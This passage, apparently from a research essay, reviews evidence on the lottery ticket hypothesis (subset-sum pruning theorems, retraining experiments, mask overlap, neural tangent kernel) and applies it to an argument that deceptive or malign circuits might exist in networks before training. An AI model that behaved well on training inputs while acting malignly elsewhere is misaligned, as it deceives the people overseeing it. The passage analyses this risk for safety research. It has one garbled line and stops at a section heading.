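These proofs concern fully connected networks. Later work extended the strong hypothesis to convolutional and residual networks, which are common in image recognition. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends it to attention, which language models use to relate each word to earlier ones.

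### Subset sums

The improvement from polynomial to logarithmic width depends on approximating each target weight with a sum of random numbers rather than a single one. Suppose we have 20 random numbers between −1 and 1, and the target weight is 0.3. The chance that any of the 20 lies within 0.01 of 0.3 is only about 18%. But 20 numbers have 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets, and most of the subset sums fall between −4 and 4. On average, about 4,500 of these sums lie within 0.01 of 0.3, and the nearest is usually only a few millionths away. We would need hundreds of thousands of random numbers to get that close with a single one.

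Each additional number doubles the count of subsets and roughly halves the error, so the number of random weights needed per target weight grows only with log(1/ε). In the network, each extra neuron multiplies its input by one random weight on the way in and another on the way out. The product of the two weights serves as one random number, and the mask determines which products are added.

Pensia and colleagues tried this on a network with 397,000 weights, which they had trained to recognize MNIST digits with 97.19% accuracy. They replaced each weight with the sum of a subset chosen from about 21 random numbers, and the accuracy didn't change. Finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

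### Whether the information lies in the weights or in the mask

In that experiment, somebody had to train the target network first, because the search requires the value of the weight it is approximating. The 20 random numbers in the example don't single out 0.3 either, since other subsets of them add up to almost exactly −0.3 and 0.7. The choice of subset determines the value, and recording that choice takes 20 bits. Writing 0.3 directly to the same precision would take about 19 bits, so the random numbers don't shorten the description.

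Pensia and colleagues proved a lower bound that makes this point more generally. Describing a target layer with d² weights, each to within ε, takes roughly d² log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 6.6 bits per weight when ε = 0.01. A random network with N weights has 2^N masks, so a mask can carry at most N bits, and N must be at least on the order of d² log(1/ε) for every target to have its own mask. This holds for any distribution of random weights, and even for weights chosen deliberately, because the weights are fixed before anyone picks the target.

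The masks that Zhou and colleagues learned could also hold a lot of information. Their MNIST network has about 266,000 weights, so a mask for it can hold up to 266,000 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, so the labels for their 55,000 training images total about 183,000 bits. The masks work on new images, so they aren't just lists of labels, but they could easily hold everything the network learned about the task.

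Selection can also work without deleting connections. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes a method that gives each connection a few fixed random values and uses training to choose among them. A network reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight. On CIFAR10, a six-layer network with eight values per connection beat the same network after ordinary training. It would be odd to say that the solution was already in the network when each connection had eight possible values and training on the data determined which one was used.

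Pruning looks like a form of training in which each weight has only two settings. Edge-popup starts from random scores and a subnetwork that performs at chance, and it takes 100 passes through the data to find a good one. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about a simplified network with only yes-or-no signals, where the random network needs just twice as many weights as the target. They write of this case, "Pruning is as hard as learning." Malach and colleagues use the known difficulty of training to show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best subnetwork for every set of data. This means that knowing good subnetworks exist doesn't help find them, but it doesn't show that they are hard to find in practice, since ordinary training has the same limitation and usually works anyway.

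Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that an important part of what SGD does may be to prune the network by driving weights to zero, which is close to the lottery ticket conjecture. Their theorem allows for this but gives little reason to believe it, since it assumes an ideal pruner that can pick any mask and doesn't describe what SGD does. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Arike thinks supermasks might be weak evidence for the conjecture.

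### Wentworth's dog detector

Wentworth doubted that today's networks contain dog-recognizing circuits before training, and several commenters replied by citing the results above. He then restated the claim more carefully. The simplest dog detector would be a single neuron that responds to dogs and not to other things. If an untrained network had one, SGD could find it easily, because the neuron's output would be correlated with the right answer and the gradient would strengthen its connections. Training would then consist of picking a winning ticket.

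He thought this was implausible because there are far too many possible functions. Even ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 possible patterns, which allows 2^1,024 functions, or about 10^308, and a photograph has vastly more inputs. He accepted that a dog detector is more likely to turn up by chance than a typical function, but not by enough to offset the number of possible functions. He found it more plausible that small circuits such as edge detectors are there by chance, with some random neurons already responding to edges.

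The pruning results don't contradict this. Before pruning, the neurons in the good subnetwork still receive signals from the rest of the network, so none of them responds to dogs until the mask cuts those connections. Wentworth concluded that there is no reason to expect SGD to strengthen these neurons for recognizing dogs, or to find the tickets that pruning finds.

Wentworth illustrated the point with an artificial network. Suppose that several connections join every pair of neurons, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Keeping only the 1/4 and the 1/16 gives a total of 0.3125, and with enough connections (and negative copies of them) we could get as close as we like to any total for any pair. We could therefore turn this network into any circuit with the same number of neurons by deleting connections. Yet every pair starts with the same connections, and he thought it would be wrong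 to say that such a network contains anything useful.

This seems to me̶an that the theorems can't settle the question alone.

One commenter replied that the random network doesn't have to be very large. The number of possible circuits is huge, but the number of subnetworks also grows exponentially, and the newer theorems require only a modest increase in width. Wentworth answered that these theorems still rely on pruning, which changes what the neurons do. The commenter accepted the distinction and agreed that "contains" can mean "contains under pruning", but asked why a single neuron should be the standard. If no neuron detects dogs but a weighted sum of several neurons does, SGD should be able to find that sum easily. Wentworth agreed that a standard between a single neuron and pruning might be right, and his own proposal uses a linear approximation of the whole network.

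A theorem by Malach and colleagues bears on the weaker standard. Deleting individual connections changes what a neuron responds to, but in a network with one hidden layer, deleting whole neurons leaves the responses of the others unchanged. They proved that deleting whole neurons is essentially as powerful as leaving the hidden neurons random and training only the weights that add up their outputs, which is the commenter's weighted sum. It is much less powerful than deleting connections. Earlier work they cite shows that such sums can't efficiently approximate even one ReLU neuron when the inputs follow a bell curve. Deeper networks and real photographs may be more favourable, but the result suggests that most of the power of the strong hypothesis comes from changing what the neurons compute.

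Some useful features seem to exist in untrained networks even without pruning. Another commenter mentioned a 2009 experiment by Jarrett and colleagues, in which small image networks with random filters did almost as well as those with trained filters. Wentworth took this to mean that simple features such as edge detectors arise by chance, while the later layers still need training.

Another test would be to leave a network's inner layers at their random values and train only the first layer, which encodes the inputs, and the last, which reads out the answer. If such a network learned a task, that would be better evidence for selection than a supermask is, because the computation in its inner layers would have been there from the start. On a simple task, though, a good encoding could account for much of the network's success.

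The commenter who mentioned the 2009 experiment also thought Wentworth was asking for too much reliability. Each connection in a random network belongs to many subnetworks, some good and some bad, and its gradient roughly measures whether it helps the good ones or the bad ones more. On this view, SGD needs only a slight advantage to begin with. Training may well start this way, but if SGD then has to turn a slight advantage into a dog detector, it is constructing much of the detector.

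### What this means for deceptive circuits

The theorem of Pensia and colleagues implies that, with high probability, a single random network contains a good approximation of every target network of a given size, and the pruning mask determines which one we get. Suppose f behaves well on all inputs, while g agrees with f on the training examples but behaves malignly on some others. If both are small enough, the same random network contains approximations of both before anyone has chosen the training data.

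In this sense, Demski was right that the malign ticket is there from the beginning, but here too its presence is no evidence of which function training will produce. Suppose that f and g differ in a single weight, which is 0.3 in f and −0.3 in g. Random numbers between −1 and 1 are as likely to be negative as positive, so on average as many subsets add up to nearly −0.3 as to nearly 0.3. To predict the outcome, we would need to know how SGD moves through the possible weights, which the theorems don't cover.

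Wentworth's objection also applies to g. If no neuron in the unpruned network computes anything like a deceptive plan, SGD has nothing of the kind to strengthen and would have to build it. A deceptive plan is presumably a much more elaborate function than a dog detector, so a random neuron is even less likely to compute it.

The theorems' guarantee also covers only target networks considerably smaller than the random network. A mask carries one bit per weight, while a trained weight can carry several, so a random network can't contain every trained network of its own size. In the ImageNet experiment, pruning a network of 69 million random weights produced a subnetwork that matched the accuracy of a trained network with 22 million weights, but fell about five percentage points short of the larger network's accuracy after training. If a deceptive system would need most of a model's capacity,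 the theorems don't guarantee that pruning the untrained model could uncover it.

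## Experiments that retrain pruned networks from their early weights

The lottery ticket conjecture is a claim about SGD, which the theorems about random networks don't cover. Retraining experiments, such as the one Frankle and Carbin ran in 2018, do use SGD, and people who say that training picks a winning ticket usually have these experiments in mind. But the experiments compare two separate training runs, one of the full network and one of the subnetwork, while the conjecture is about what happens during the full network's run.

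### Trainable alone, or used in training

A commenter under *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, apparently Daniel Filan, objected that the 2018 paper shows only that the subnetwork left after training and pruning could have learned the task alone, not that SGD finds a ticket. The subnetwork's weights may end up with quite different values when it is trained alone than when it is trained as part of the full network. Filan had made much the same argument to Kokotajlo.

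For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs (w₁ + w₂)·x, the right answer is x, and training starts from w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0. Both weights get the same gradient, so training raises each by 0.4 and stops at w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4. Pruning removes the smaller weight, w₂. If we reset w₁ to 0.2 and train it alone, it rises to 1 and the network gets every answer right. So w₁ can produce the right output by itself, but in the full network it contributed three fifths of the output, and SGD trained both weights.

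Another commenter under the same post drew the opposite conclusion from the 2018 result. Because the ticket trains well without the pruned weights, he concluded that weights which end up useless are useless from the beginning, rather than "catalysts" that help the network reach its solution without being part of it. That is a reasonable reading of the small networks in the original paper, but it doesn't hold up well in larger ones.

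### Two copies of the same network

By 2019 other researchers had found that the original procedure failed on larger image classifiers. Frankle and colleagues looked for the reason with a test of how much the outcome of training depends on chance:

1. Train a network for k steps, where k may be zero.
2. Make two copies and finish training each one with the images in a different random order (and with different random alterations to the images).
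3. Average the two sets of final weights in varying proportions, and measure the error of each resulting network.

The third step is to measure the error E along the straight line between the two networks' final weights, W₁ and W₂, by computing E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) as α goes from 0 to 1. The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the mean error of the two networks. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, meaning that they lie in the same low-error region. Frankle and colleagues call the network at step k stable if the barrier is below two percentage points.

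Only the smallest network, the one for MNIST, was stable at initialization. In all the others, error in the middle of the line between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights. These full networks became stable later in training, generally after their pruned subnetworks did. The table gives the share of training each needed to become stable.

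| Network and task | Full network | Pruned subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |

At these levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. The ResNet-20 subnetwork matched it with weights reset to their values at step 500, but with weights reset to step 0, it was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network and did no better than a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size.

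The ResNet-50 results also bear on Filan's objection. After five passes through ImageNet, the order of the images no longer affects which region the pruned subnetwork reaches when it trains alone, but it still affects where the full network ends up until the eighteenth pass. During that period, the full network can't just be training this ticket while the other weights become irrelevant, because otherwise the barrier between the two copies of the full network would also have disappeared.

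However, two networks can compute the same thing even when there is a barrier between them. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change a network's behaviour, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks may well produce a bad network. Frankle and colleagues also expect that curved paths of low error connect all the networks they examined. The test shows that chance early in training determines which set of weights the network reaches, but it doesn't show how differently those sets of weights solve the task.

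### What remains of "present at initialization"

Frankle and colleagues stopped using the term "winning ticket" for subnetworks reset to their weights from a later training step, because those weights are no longer random and so the subnetworks haven't won any lottery at initialization. They write instead that such subnetworks "emerge" early in training.

This early training is a small percentage of the full run, but it uses a substantial amount of data. ResNet-20's 500 steps use 128 images each, or 64,000 in total, which is more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10. ResNet-50 needs about five passes through ImageNet. During these steps, the weights that pruning will later remove help determine the values of the surviving weights. This makes the removed weights look rather like the catalysts that the commenter had ruled out.

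The result also depends on the training method. With a lower learning rate (smaller weight updates), or a rate that rises gradually over the first 30,000 steps, subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 matched the full networks even when retrained from their weights at step 0. These settings lowered the full ResNet-20's accuracy by two or three points, but the gradual rise lowered the full VGG-16's by only 0.3 points. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) similarly reports that researchers can reset large networks all the way to initialization if the training method is stable in the sense above.

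We can't tell from random weights alone whether they contain a winning ticket. The same weights can contain one when the network is trained at a low learning rate and, as far as anyone can find, none when the rate is higher. This fits the view that a ticket is a good starting point for training better than the view that it is a finished circuit, since a finished circuit would be there whatever the learning rate.

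Movva, Carbin and Frankle, in *Studying the Consistency and Composability of Lottery Ticket Pruning Masks*, tested more directly whether the initialization determines the ticket. They trained several copies of one randomly initialized ResNet-20 on CIFAR10, changing only the order of the data, and compared the masks that pruning produced. The masks did not overlap much more than random masks would. Two random masks that each keep 20% of the weights have, on average, a fifth of their kept weights in common. When the copies shared the first few passes of training, their masks overlapped significantly more.

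If SGD selected one lucky subnetwork, it should have selected roughly the same one in each copy. A defender of the conjecture could reply that a large network contains many winning tickets and that the order of the data determines which of them wins. That is possible, but then the initialization determines much less than the lottery picture suggests.

Movva and colleagues also combined the masks, keeping either only the weights that survived in every copy or all the weights that survived in any copy, and retrained the result. For a given number of weights, both methods did as well as ordinary pruning of a single network, even when the masks came from ten copies. If each run had trained the same core ticket along with some accidental extras, we might expect the weights common to all ten runs to isolate the core and do better than a single run's mask, but they only matched it.

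These findings weaken step 3 of Demski's argument, at least for tickets of this kind. If good subnetworks appear only after some training, the ones the malign regime T′ would use may depend on early steps taken under T′. Training on T takes different early steps and may never produce those subnetworks. The two regimes share most of their examples, so the difference could be small, but the malign ticket's presence no longer follows from set theory alone.

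### What the mask carries back

The retraining experiments also give the early network a mask from the end of training, which it couldn't have had at the time. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked what information this mask contains. It must contain some, because earlier work had found higher error with random masks and with masks that remove the weights that are smallest early in training.

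A network with only three weights can be pictured as a point in a room. Setting one weight to zero confines the network to a flat plane through the room, and the mask determines which plane. Good solutions occupy some region of the room, and most planes may miss it. Paul and colleagues found evidence that pruning succeeds when the resulting plane cuts through the region around the solution the network has just reached. Retraining from the early weights then leads back to that region.

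SGD can return to the same region after pruning because, by that stage of training, it tolerates large changes to the weights. When Paul and colleagues shifted the early weights in random directions, as far as the mask would have moved them, the networks still trained to the same region. When they used weights from too early in training, successive rounds of pruning produced solutions that were less accurate than the full network and lay in different regions from one another.

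This gives some support to Kokotajlo's intuition that the ticket before training and the ticket after it belong together. Paul and colleagues also cite work by Evci and colleagues, who compared a gradually pruned network with the same subnetwork retrained from early weights, and found that the two were linearly connected and computed similar functions. But the mask was chosen based on where the first run ended, so reaching a similar solution with it doesn't show that the solution was already determined at the start of training.

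The match with the original network is also looser than it first appears. Pruning usually removes 20% of the remaining weights per round, so it takes about ten rounds to reach 11%. Each round's solution tends to be linearly connected to the next, but on ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found barriers between the earliest and the sparsest of the solutions that matched the full network's accuracy.

The need for so many rounds is some evidence against the conjecture. If SGD strengthened one small ticket and dampened everything else, we could delete everything else after the first run and lose very little. But removing a large share of the weights at once works less well than removing them gradually. Paul and colleagues found that each round of retraining produces new small weights that are safe to remove. So the sparsest mask comes from many training runs, and the first run hadn't already singled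 out that subnetwork.

Some of what training adds is in the signs of the weights, which Zhou and colleagues had found to matter more than their sizes. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a 2024 finding by Gadhikar and Burkholz that resetting the weights can fail because it discards signs learned in training, which a sparse network has too few weights to relearn easily. A full network can apparently correct its signs more easily. If so, the extra weights help build the solution as well as providing more tickets to choose from.

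Researchers have also tried to find tickets without fully training the network first. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) argue that fast methods for pruning at initialization do badly partly because they score each weight separately, ignoring how weights depend on one another. Their method searches over whole masks near initialization, and it works particularly well when the search aims to make the sparse network's outputs resemble the full network's. This suggests that a good ticket preserves what the full network does, though it doesn't show whether SGD concentrates on that ticket when all the weights are present.

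### Tickets that work on other tasks

If a ticket stored a solution to one task, it should help little with a different one. In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) tested this on six image datasets, ranging from Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) to ImageNet and Places365 (a large collection of scenes). They found a ticket on one dataset, reset its weights to early values and trained it on another. They gave the final layer fresh random weights each time because the datasets have different numbers of classes.

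Tickets from ImageNet and Places365 did nearly as well on every other dataset as tickets found on that dataset itself. Tickets from large datasets transferred better than tickets from small ones. The number of classes also mattered. Tickets from CIFAR100 consistently transferred better than tickets from CIFAR10, which has the same number of training images (50,000) but ten classes instead of a hundred. A large network had overfitted badly on Fashion-MNIST, and with light pruning it did much better there using a ticket from another dataset than one found on Fashion-MNIST.

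A starting point that makes training easier on images in general would explain this pattern much better than a stored classifier would. It's hard to see why a stored classifier for clothing would do worse on clothing than one for scenes. Tickets for one of the networks also transferred between SGD and Adam, another common training method, which again suggests something fairly general.

Someone who believes that training selects existing circuits could answer that tickets hold general-purpose parts, such as edge detectors, which Wentworth agrees may arise by chance. The experiment can't rule this out, partly because Morcos and colleagues reset the weights to their values after one pass through the smaller datasets, or three passes through ImageNet and Places365, rather than to their initial values. Some of what transferred may therefore be features the network had already learned.

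Part of a winning ticket's benefit is unrelated to circuits. In a control experiment on CIFAR10, Morcos and colleagues filled a ticket's mask with new random weights and then shuffled the mask. Shuffling it within each layer, which keeps the number of weights in each layer the same, did some damage, but shuffling it across the whole network did far more. Much of the useful information in the mask was therefore how many weights to keep in each layer. The first layer of one of their networks has only 1,792 weights, and removing 99% of them would leave 18, so a mask that spares this layer has a large advantage whatever its weights compute. The winning tickets still beat all these controls, so their particular weights mattered as well. Tickets found on the dataset they were tested on also often did slightly better than tickets from other datasets, and all six datasets involve classifying natural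 images.

Tickets can also transfer between networks of different depths. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) describes stretching a ticket from a shallower network to fit a deeper one by copying layers. Tickets stretched from 20 layers to 32 worked better than tickets stretched from 14, and two training runs starting from them also ended closer to the same region. The copied layers weren't part of the deeper network's random initialization, so a ticket doesn't have to come from a network's own initialization to help it train.

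The best recent evidence for a form of selection comes from toy networks simple enough for researchers to read the pattern of weights that represents each feature. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) describes a winning ticket as a set of locations that are already close to the patterns the network will eventually use. Both the mask and the starting values matter, but SGD still has to "reconstruct" the patterns from that rough, random start. This is closer to Nanda's suggestion about induction circuits than to the idea that SGD finds a finished circuit.

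### The test that Filan proposed

Filan suggested checking whether the tickets that researchers find by pruning a trained network are the same subnetworks as supermasks. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* sets this out as a research proposal. Arike writes that if the two methods picked nearly identical subnetworks from the same random network, that would be very strong evidence for the conjecture. It would mean that training had strengthened a subnetwork that was already good at the task.

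Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The closest work is by Zhou and colleagues, who found that masks from trained networks did much worse than masks learned directly when both were applied to the same untrained weights. The two kinds of mask therefore can't be identical, although they could still overlap a great deal.

The proposed test would also need a baseline. Movva and colleagues found that pruning two copies of the same network gives masks that barely overlap, so we could learn little from a low overlap between a pruned ticket and a supermask. It would be more useful to check whether a ticket resembles a supermask more than it resembles a ticket from another run. Filan pointed out that comparing the weights themselves is also difficult. With ReLU neurons, we can double all the weights going into a neuron and halve all the weights coming out without changing what the network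 computes, so two networks with quite different weights may compute the same function.

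## The linear approximation of training and the tangent space version of the hypothesis

Wentworth doubted that an untrained network contains a dog detector that SGD could find, but he still thought that training selects from a set of candidates fixed at initialization. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, he proposed that the tickets are whole functions from inputs to outputs rather than subnetworks, and that they make up what he calls the tangent space of the initial network.

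### Tickets as functions

Write f(x, θ) for the network's output on input x when its weights are θ, and θ₀ for the starting weights. Training changes the weights by some amount Δθ. If the change is small enough, the first-order expansion is a good approximation of the new output:

f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∂f/∂θᵢ(x, θ₀)

Here Δθᵢ is the change in the i-th weight, and ∂f/∂θᵢ(x, θ₀) is the rate at which the output on x changes as that weight moves away from its starting value. The sum runs over every weight in the network. The tangent space is the set of all functions of x that the right-hand side can produce for any choice of Δθ, even one too large for the approximation to be accurate, and each of these functions is a ticket.

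The starting weights determine every derivative on the right-hand side, so they determine the whole set of tickets before the network sees any data. If the training inputs are x₁, x₂ and so on, with right answers y₁, y₂ and so on, a ticket fits the data when, for every example k,

yₖ = f(xₖ, θ₀) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∂f/∂θᵢ(xₖ, θ₀).

This is a system of linear equations with one equation per example and one unknown per weight. A network with ten million weights trained on 50,000 examples gives far more unknowns than equations, so the system normally has infinitely many solutions. In Wentworth's account, SGD throws out the tickets that don't fit the examples and in effect picks one of the rest at random, a claim he takes from work by Mingard and colleagues on sampling random networks.

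One commenter saw a tension with Wentworth's doubt that the initial network contains a dog detector. If training stays in the tangent space and networks learn to recognize dogs, the commenter argued, then a dog detector must have been there already. Someone replied that this is nearly right, but that the building blocks are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights in all layers at once, not the outputs of neurons. A weighted sum of millions of these derivatives can detect dogs even if no neuron in the initial network does.

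### Why the weights of a wide network barely move

Wentworth's proposal depends on Δθ being small. This is true of very wide networks under certain conditions, as Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018. A network with one hidden layer of N neurons shows why. Suppose its output is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼx),

where φ is a fixed function and the weights aⱼ and wⱼ start at random values of around 1. The factor 1/√N keeps the starting output at a reasonable size however wide the network is.

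Moving one weight by δ changes the output by about δ/√N. If training moves all the weights in the helpful direction, these effects add up to about N × δ/√N, or δ√N. So changing the output by 1 takes a movement of about 1/√N in each weight, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and 0.001 for a million. The error of the linear approximation comes mostly from terms of size δ²/√N, about one per neuron. With δ = 1/√N, these terms add up to about 1/√N at most, so the error also shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider.

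Researchers usually describe this limit with the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

κ(x, x′) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂θᵢ(x, θ) · ∂f/∂θᵢ(x′, θ).

The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a training step on input x′ affects the output on input x. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) explains that if this kernel stays constant, training the network is the same as training its linear approximation. The kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width and a very small learning rate, if the initial weights have the right scale. Training then becomes kernel regression, a much older statistical method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples.

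As the width grows toward this limit, the kernel depends less on the network's random starting weights. Two extremely wide networks with different starting weights have nearly the same kernel, so neither has a better set of tickets than the other.

### One Newton step

A reader of Wentworth's post asked whether all of SGD's small updates add up to a single update from the starting weights. Wentworth answered that they add up to a single Newton step. Newton's method solves an equation by replacing the function with its tangent at the current guess and jumping to the point where the tangent gives the required value. This usually takes several jumps for a curved function, but a linear function is its own tangent, so the first jump lands on a solution.

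Gradient descent is slower even when the equations are linear. Another commenter objected that with one example of type A and a hundred of type B, the initial gradient points overwhelmingly towards solving B. Suppose weight u controls the answer to A, weight v controls the answer to B, both start at zero, and the loss is

(u + 1)² + 100(v − 1)².

The solution is u = −1 and v = 1, but the first gradient step moves v a hundred times as far as u. With a step size of 0.005, v reaches its target at once, and u then needs about 460 steps to get within 1% of its own. A Newton step would solve both at once. So the commenter was right about the initial gradient, but the tangent space hypothesis doesn't require that gradient to point at the solution. It requires only that the solution lie in the tangent space, and gradient descent may take as many steps as it likes to get there. (Nobody would train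 a large network with an actual Newton step. Wentworth notes that having more unknowns than equations would cause numerical trouble.)

### An example with two weights

Consider a network with a single neuron that computes sin(bx) and multiplies it by a, so that f(x) = a sin(bx), with both weights starting at 1. The derivative with respect to a is sin(bx), and the derivative with respect to b is ax cos(bx). At the starting weights these are sin x and x cos x, so every function in the tangent space has the form

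(1 + Δa) sin x + Δb · x cos x.

The linear version is accurate for small changes. Raising b to 1.01 gives sin(1.01x), and at x = 2 the two differ by less than 0.0002.

Now suppose the target function is sin 3x. The real network can compute it exactly, with a = 1 and b = 3, but no function in the tangent space equals it. At x = π, sin 3x and sin x are both zero and x cos x is −π, so Δb must be zero. At x = π/2, sin 3x is −1 and sin x is 1, so the coefficient of sin x must be −1. That leaves −sin x, which is −0.5 at x = π/6, where sin 3x is 1. If we set Δb to 2 in the linear version anyway, it outputs about −6.3 at x = π instead of zero.

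The weight b sets the frequency the neuron responds to. Changing b makes the neuron detect something else, which is feature learning. The linear version has two fixed features, sin x and x cos x, and training only adjusts how much of each to use. This is close to pure selection, because the data don't affect which features are available. The example also shows how a ticket can exist without any neuron computing it, since the network's only neuron starts out computing sin x and nothing in the network outputs x cos x.

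A model that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. If the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and π, raising b slightly above 1 increases the squared error, so gradient descent starts by lowering b, away from the target value of 3. Anyone who thinks training constructs features still has to explain how SGD finds them.

### Why this version worries Demski more

Kokotajlo replied to Demski that a ticket might be harmless until the malign training regime T′ makes it malign. This reply applies less well to the tangent space than to subnetworks, because the tickets in the tangent space are functions that training can choose but can't alter. Every function in the tangent space that fits the training data is a candidate from the start, including any that behave malignly on other inputs.

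The example with two weights can show both the worry and a limit to it. Let the training set T consist of one example, x = π/4, where the right answer is √2, twice the starting output. In the linear version, many pairs of Δa and Δb fit:

| Function | Δa | Δb | Output at x = π/4 | Output at x = π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: 2 sin x | 1 | 0 | √2 | 0 |
| "Malign" | 0 | 1.27 | √2 | −4 |
| Nearest to the starting weights | 0.62 | 0.49 | √2 | −1.5 |

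If T′ consists of the same example plus a requirement that the output be −4 at x = π, training on T′ produces the malign function. That function was already among the candidates for T, and it has the same loss on T as the intended one, as Demski says.

But training on T doesn't produce the malign solution. When the model is linear in its weights and the loss is squared error, ordinary gradient descent converges to the solution closest to the starting weights. The malign solution is 1.27 away from them, while the closest solution is 0.79 away. More generally, a solution for T′ must satisfy all of T's equations and some more, so it can't be closer to the start than the nearest solution for T. If the nearest solutions for T and T′ differ, training on T never ends at the one for T′.

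So in the linear model, the existence of a malign candidate matters only if the nearest solution that fits the real training data is itself malign. The randomness in Wentworth's random choice among tickets also has to come from the starting weights, because once they are fixed, gradient descent involves no further randomness.

That is only partly reassuring, because the nearest solution in the table isn't the intended function either, and being close to the random starting weights doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new inputs. But it does mean Demski's argument needs a further premise about which solutions are near those weights.

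A very wide network's tangent space can approximate any reasonable function on inputs of a fixed size. In the forum thread *NTK doesn't learn features because the feature class at initialization is a universal class*, one participant suggested that this is why the features never change, since no new ones are needed. The other replied that approximating any function and learning features are basically unrelated. He pointed out that a method can fit any finite string of zeros and ones and still fall far short of Solomonoff induction, which learns to predict any computable pattern. A lookup table, for example, can store any string but can't predict the next bit. By the same reasoning, the tangent space could contain a good approximation of a deceptive function, and training could still need an enormous amount of data to single it out.

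It's also unclear whether such a function would be deceptive in the sense of "Risks from Learned Optimization", which requires the system to search internally for ways to reach its goal. If the neurons keep their random behaviour and training can only slightly adjust their combined output, the network might imitate a schemer's answers on some inputs, but it is hard to see where the search would happen.

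### The dispute over feature learning

In April 2021, *NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features* described the main weakness of Wentworth's picture. In a very wide network, the output is a sum over so many neurons that it can change a great deal while no single neuron changes noticeably. A neuron that detects cars after training must therefore have detected them before training. According to the post, this is extremely unlikely for any function of much complexity. Yet researchers do find neurons in trained networks that respond to curves, elements of grammar or cats.

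Wentworth first objected that the argument covered only one step of gradient descent. The post's author answered that the result holds after any number of steps, and Wentworth accepted this after checking the original proof. He remained sceptical of the interpretation, since useful features might be combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. The author conceded that a few special combinations change, but expected almost all to stay the same.

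They also disagreed about transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is adapted to another, often with little data. Wentworth pointed out that the first task moves the starting point for the second, which affects which of many solutions training finds. The author called this the minimal amount of transfer possible. If both tasks involve eyes, the first helps with the second only if eyes are related to the right answer in the same way in both. If the sign of the second task's answers is flipped, training on the first task hurts, whereas a network that had learned an eye detector could use it in either case.

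### Kosoy's test

*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* credits Vanessa Kosoy with proposing a direct test of Wentworth's claim. The test is to find the function with the lowest loss in a randomly initialized network's tangent space, then compare it with the same network after ordinary training. With squared error, finding that function means solving one large linear system and using some rule to choose among the many solutions. If the two perform about equally well, the tangent space may contain all that training needs.

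A reply under Wentworth's post reported that researchers had done this for infinitely wide networks and that the kernels generally did worse, "but not by a lot". Simpler methods could already handle most of the tasks. A comparison cited in the debate about feature learning found a gap of 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet. Much wider networks narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

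Fort and colleagues ran a similar test that also shows when the linear approximation starts to work. They trained ResNet-20 normally on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 for some number of epochs (passes through the data), then replaced the network with its linear approximation at that point and trained only the approximation. Switching at epoch zero is close to Kosoy's test. Switching after three or four epochs instead cut the error to a third or less. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of normal training.

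The procedure after the switch is the same each time, so the improvement must come from the tangent space, which contained much better functions to select from after a few epochs of training. During those epochs, the order of the images still determined which low-error region the network would end up in. Fort and colleagues also tried the very low learning rates that the theory assumes, and normal training still beat the linear version during the first few epochs.

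For Demski's argument, this means the candidates late in training aren't the ones that existed at initialization. T and T′ could produce different tangent spaces within a few epochs, and a malign function available in one might be missing from the other.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, studied how the gap changes with more data, since a single comparison can depend heavily on dataset size. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images. Its error on new images fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples. The last column below is calculated from the exponents, since halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

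| Model | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model from the initial network | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Real network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The real network's advantage therefore grows with the size of the dataset. The advantage remained at a learning rate three times higher (0.333) or ten times lower (0.262), and without momentum or random batches. Vyas and colleagues don't claim that the same holds for every dataset and architecture.

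They also extracted the kernel after training. It did about as well as the network when fitted to the same examples, so the change in the kernel accounts for the network's advantage. But when they took the kernel from a network trained on 64,000 images and fitted it to datasets of other sizes, it had an exponent of only 0.097. This kernel was better than the one from 16,000 images, so the features were still improving with more data.

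### Where the linear picture holds

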